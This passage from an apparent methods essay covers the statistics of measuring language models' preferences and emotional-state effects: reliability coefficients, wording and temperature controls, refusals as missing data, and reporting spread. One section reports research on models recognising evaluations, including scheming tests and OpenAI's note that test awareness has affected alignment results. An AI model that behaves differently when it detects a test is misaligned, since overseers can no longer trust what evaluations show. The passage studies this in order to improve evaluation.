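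The figure of 38 is very uncertain, because the consistent part of the profile is small and comes from only five models. If the disturbances are normally distributed, Hung's variances imply a 95% interval for G of roughly 0.04 to 0.58, so the number of instruments needed could be anywhere from about 15 to more than 500. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a G of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, in a similar analysis of how five models' safety scores vary with the test and the software around the model.

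G can also be low because the models are alike, since it compares disturbances with the differences between models. The average profiles of the five remaining models had correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 with one another, which leaves few differences to measure. Claude and Hermes, which Hung had to exclude, agreed less with the rest, though Hermes's scores were very noisy.

An evaluator who wants to know only how one model ranks the 15 outcomes, not how it compares with others, can also count the part of the ranking that models share. Hung's variances then give a G of about 0.65 with five instruments, and 11 would be enough to reach 0.80. The study's claim that a single instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in a profile applies to what sets a model apart, and understates how well one instrument measures the model's preferences as a whole.

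The instruments may also disagree because they measure different things. Forced choices and predictions of those choices gave nearly identical rankings (r = 0.99), and the two points tasks largely agreed with each other (r = 0.86). But forced choices had almost no correlation with one points task (r = 0.01) and correlated negatively with the other (r = −0.29). In the points tasks, the model is told to collect as many points as possible, so its answers partly measure how strictly it follows that goal. Averaging 38 such formats would produce a stable number, but it might be unclear what that number measures.

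Reliability also varied widely between outcomes. G was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for weight deletion, loss of computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory loss. G measures only differences between models, so a zero could mean either that the models are indifferent to an outcome or that all five have much the same preference about it.

Hung varied the instruments but not the states. The study had no emotional stories or writing tasks and used a single deployment context. Each instrument had only one wording, so some of the 87.6% may be due to phrasing rather than format. The result doesn't show how much a frightening story changes a profile, but it shows that an evaluator who tests 29 states with one instrument could get a precise answer that another instrument would contradict.

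### Adding states to the design

If states vary as well, the coefficient becomes

G = σ²(mo) / [ σ²(mo) + σ²(mso)/nₛ + σ²(mio)/nᵢ + σ²(msio)/(nₛ nᵢ) + σ²(e)/(nₛ nᵢ nᵣ) ],

where s stands for the state and nₛ is the number of states. Nobody has yet estimated all of these variances for preferences, so the next table uses invented ones: 2 for repeats and 1 for everything else. Every design uses 16 answers per model and outcome.

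| States | Instruments | Repeats | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.59 |

Using 16 states with one instrument is worse than using four states and four instruments, because adding states does not reduce the instrument's own effect.

These figures treat the four states as a random sample. If the evaluator makes a claim about only those four, their effect on the profile is part of what the evaluation measures, and G for the last design rises to 0.74. Kishore accepts such higher figures as long as the evaluator limits the claim to the states sampled.

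Using G in this way treats shifts between states as error to average out, which makes sense when the goal is to measure what a model usually prefers. In a study of moods, σ²(mso) is the quantity of interest, since a large value is evidence that the model's utilities depend on its state.

A pilot study can identify the main sources of variance before the evaluator runs a full design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used this approach on several benchmarks. In a safety test where models graded other models' answers, the choice of grader was the largest source of variance, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. In a multiple-choice test of knowledge, most of the variance came from the questions. Using three prompts and three graders for the safety test cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of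 the usual design. The largest design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

### Controls for wording, temperature and irrelevant text

A model only ever reads a particular text, not a state in the abstract, so to learn what fear does, the evaluator needs several frightening stories and several calm ones of similar length and style. Suppose the share of gambles a model accepts varies with a standard deviation of 8 points among stories with the same emotion. With one story of each kind, the estimated effect of fear has a standard error of at least 11 points, however many gambles the model faces. With ten of each, it can fall to 3.6 points. Coda-Forno and colleagues' three texts per emotion would give about 6.5 points.

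An evaluation should also word each question in several ways. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared published scores of text-encoding models with the same models' scores under many other prompts. Some published scores were near the top of the range and others near the bottom. Error bars that ignore the variation between wordings are too small, and in two of Messing's applications they were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the reported error keeps shrinking while the error from the wording stays the same.

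Kishore suggests using six to ten paraphrases of a question and having two experts confirm that they mean the same thing. A paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something different. The text used to induce a state needs the same check, since a frightening story may also change what the model believes about the options.

Repeating part of the experiment at other temperatures shows whether an effect depends on how the sampler turns logits into answers. Lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the differences between wordings or instruments. Messing treats temperature like a drug dose, which the experimenter sets and reports, rather than averaging over it like a random sample.

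Finally, a passage of irrelevant text as long as the story shows how much of an effect comes from length alone. An effect of context is convincing if it is clearly larger than the effects of all these controls. Trhlik and colleagues found this for writing tasks when they compared them with paraphrases and temperature.

### Missing answers and refusals

A model may refuse to choose, give an unusable answer or reach the length limit while reasoning. In Hung's study, Claude gave usable answers to 63.3% of the scored questions and refused 18.4%. Hermes gave usable answers to 37.1%, partly because 32.4% of its responses reached the length limit. The format also affected the rate of usable answers, which was 71.9% for the question about exchange rates and 92.3% for the points task with costs described in words.

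Leaving out refusals can hide an effect. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 gambles after a calm story. After a frightening one, it refuses to answer 40 questions and accepts 30 of the remaining 60 gambles. The acceptance rate among its answers is 50% in both states, so fear seems to have had no effect. If the model had answered all 100 questions, it might have accepted anywhere from 30 to 70 gambles. The evaluator should report that range and the refusal rate for each state. In a deployed product, a refusal is also an outcome, because it leaves the customer's money where it is.

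Some statistical methods can cope with randomly missing data. When Kishore deleted 3% of the artificial grades at random, the estimated variances hardly changed. But if fear or a certain question format causes refusals, the gaps aren't random, and no standard correction is safe. Longer response limits would probably recover many of Hermes's answers. The exchange-rate question needs a different design for Claude, whose usable answers were all exactly zero.

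Gemini also answered zero 96% of the time in the exchange-rate format but stayed in the main analysis. Rescaling such nearly constant scores magnifies the few exceptions, so part of the measured disagreement between instruments may come from these answers. They can't be the main cause, because more than 80% of the variance between models still depended on the instrument after the exchange-rate format was removed.

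Excluding models also changes the claim. Hung's main figures leave out Claude models, for which such measurements currently matter most, because their developer, Anthropic, publishes welfare assessments of its models and has promised to ask them about their preferences before retiring them.

### Models that recognise a test

The states in an evaluation may all look like tests, unlike those in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

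This measures how recognisable a test is when a model is asked about it, but the model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

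Sampling more emotional stories doesn't solve this problem. The model sees the same exam-like forced choice after each story, so the average over states will contain the full effect of being tested. To estimate that effect, the evaluator can present the same trade-off both as a direct question and inside an ordinary task. For example, the model could choose between a gamble and a sure amount in one condition, and divide a user's savings between shares and a deposit account in the other. The ordinary task also measures behaviour directly, which matters because models can describe their attitude to risk differently without acting differently.

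### Reporting the spread

Averaging over states hides the differences between them that the evaluation was designed to find. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists alternatives that researchers have proposed for evaluations with many prompts, including the best case, the worst case and quantiles of the scores. Quantiles are also useful for states, because the rate that 95% of states stay below is easier to estimate than the rate in the worst state, and a single odd story affects it less.

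The raw spread between states includes sampling noise, which the evaluator has to subtract. If ten states all have a true rate of 10% and each has only 20 runs, their observed rates will show a standard deviation of about 7 points. A simple estimate of the real variance between states is the variance of the observed rates p̂ minus the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs in a state. If the result is near zero or negative, the data provide no evidence that the states differ.

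Trhlik and colleagues recommend stating which contexts any claim about a model's preferences is based on. Their own study left out legal, medical and research texts. For the savings model, a useful report would list the 100 states, how the evaluator drew them, the wordings, the instruments and the refusals in each state. It would also give the average rate of 4.9% with its standard error of 1.3 points, the standard deviation of about 12 points between states, and the 40% rate in the worst state, measured again with fresh runs.
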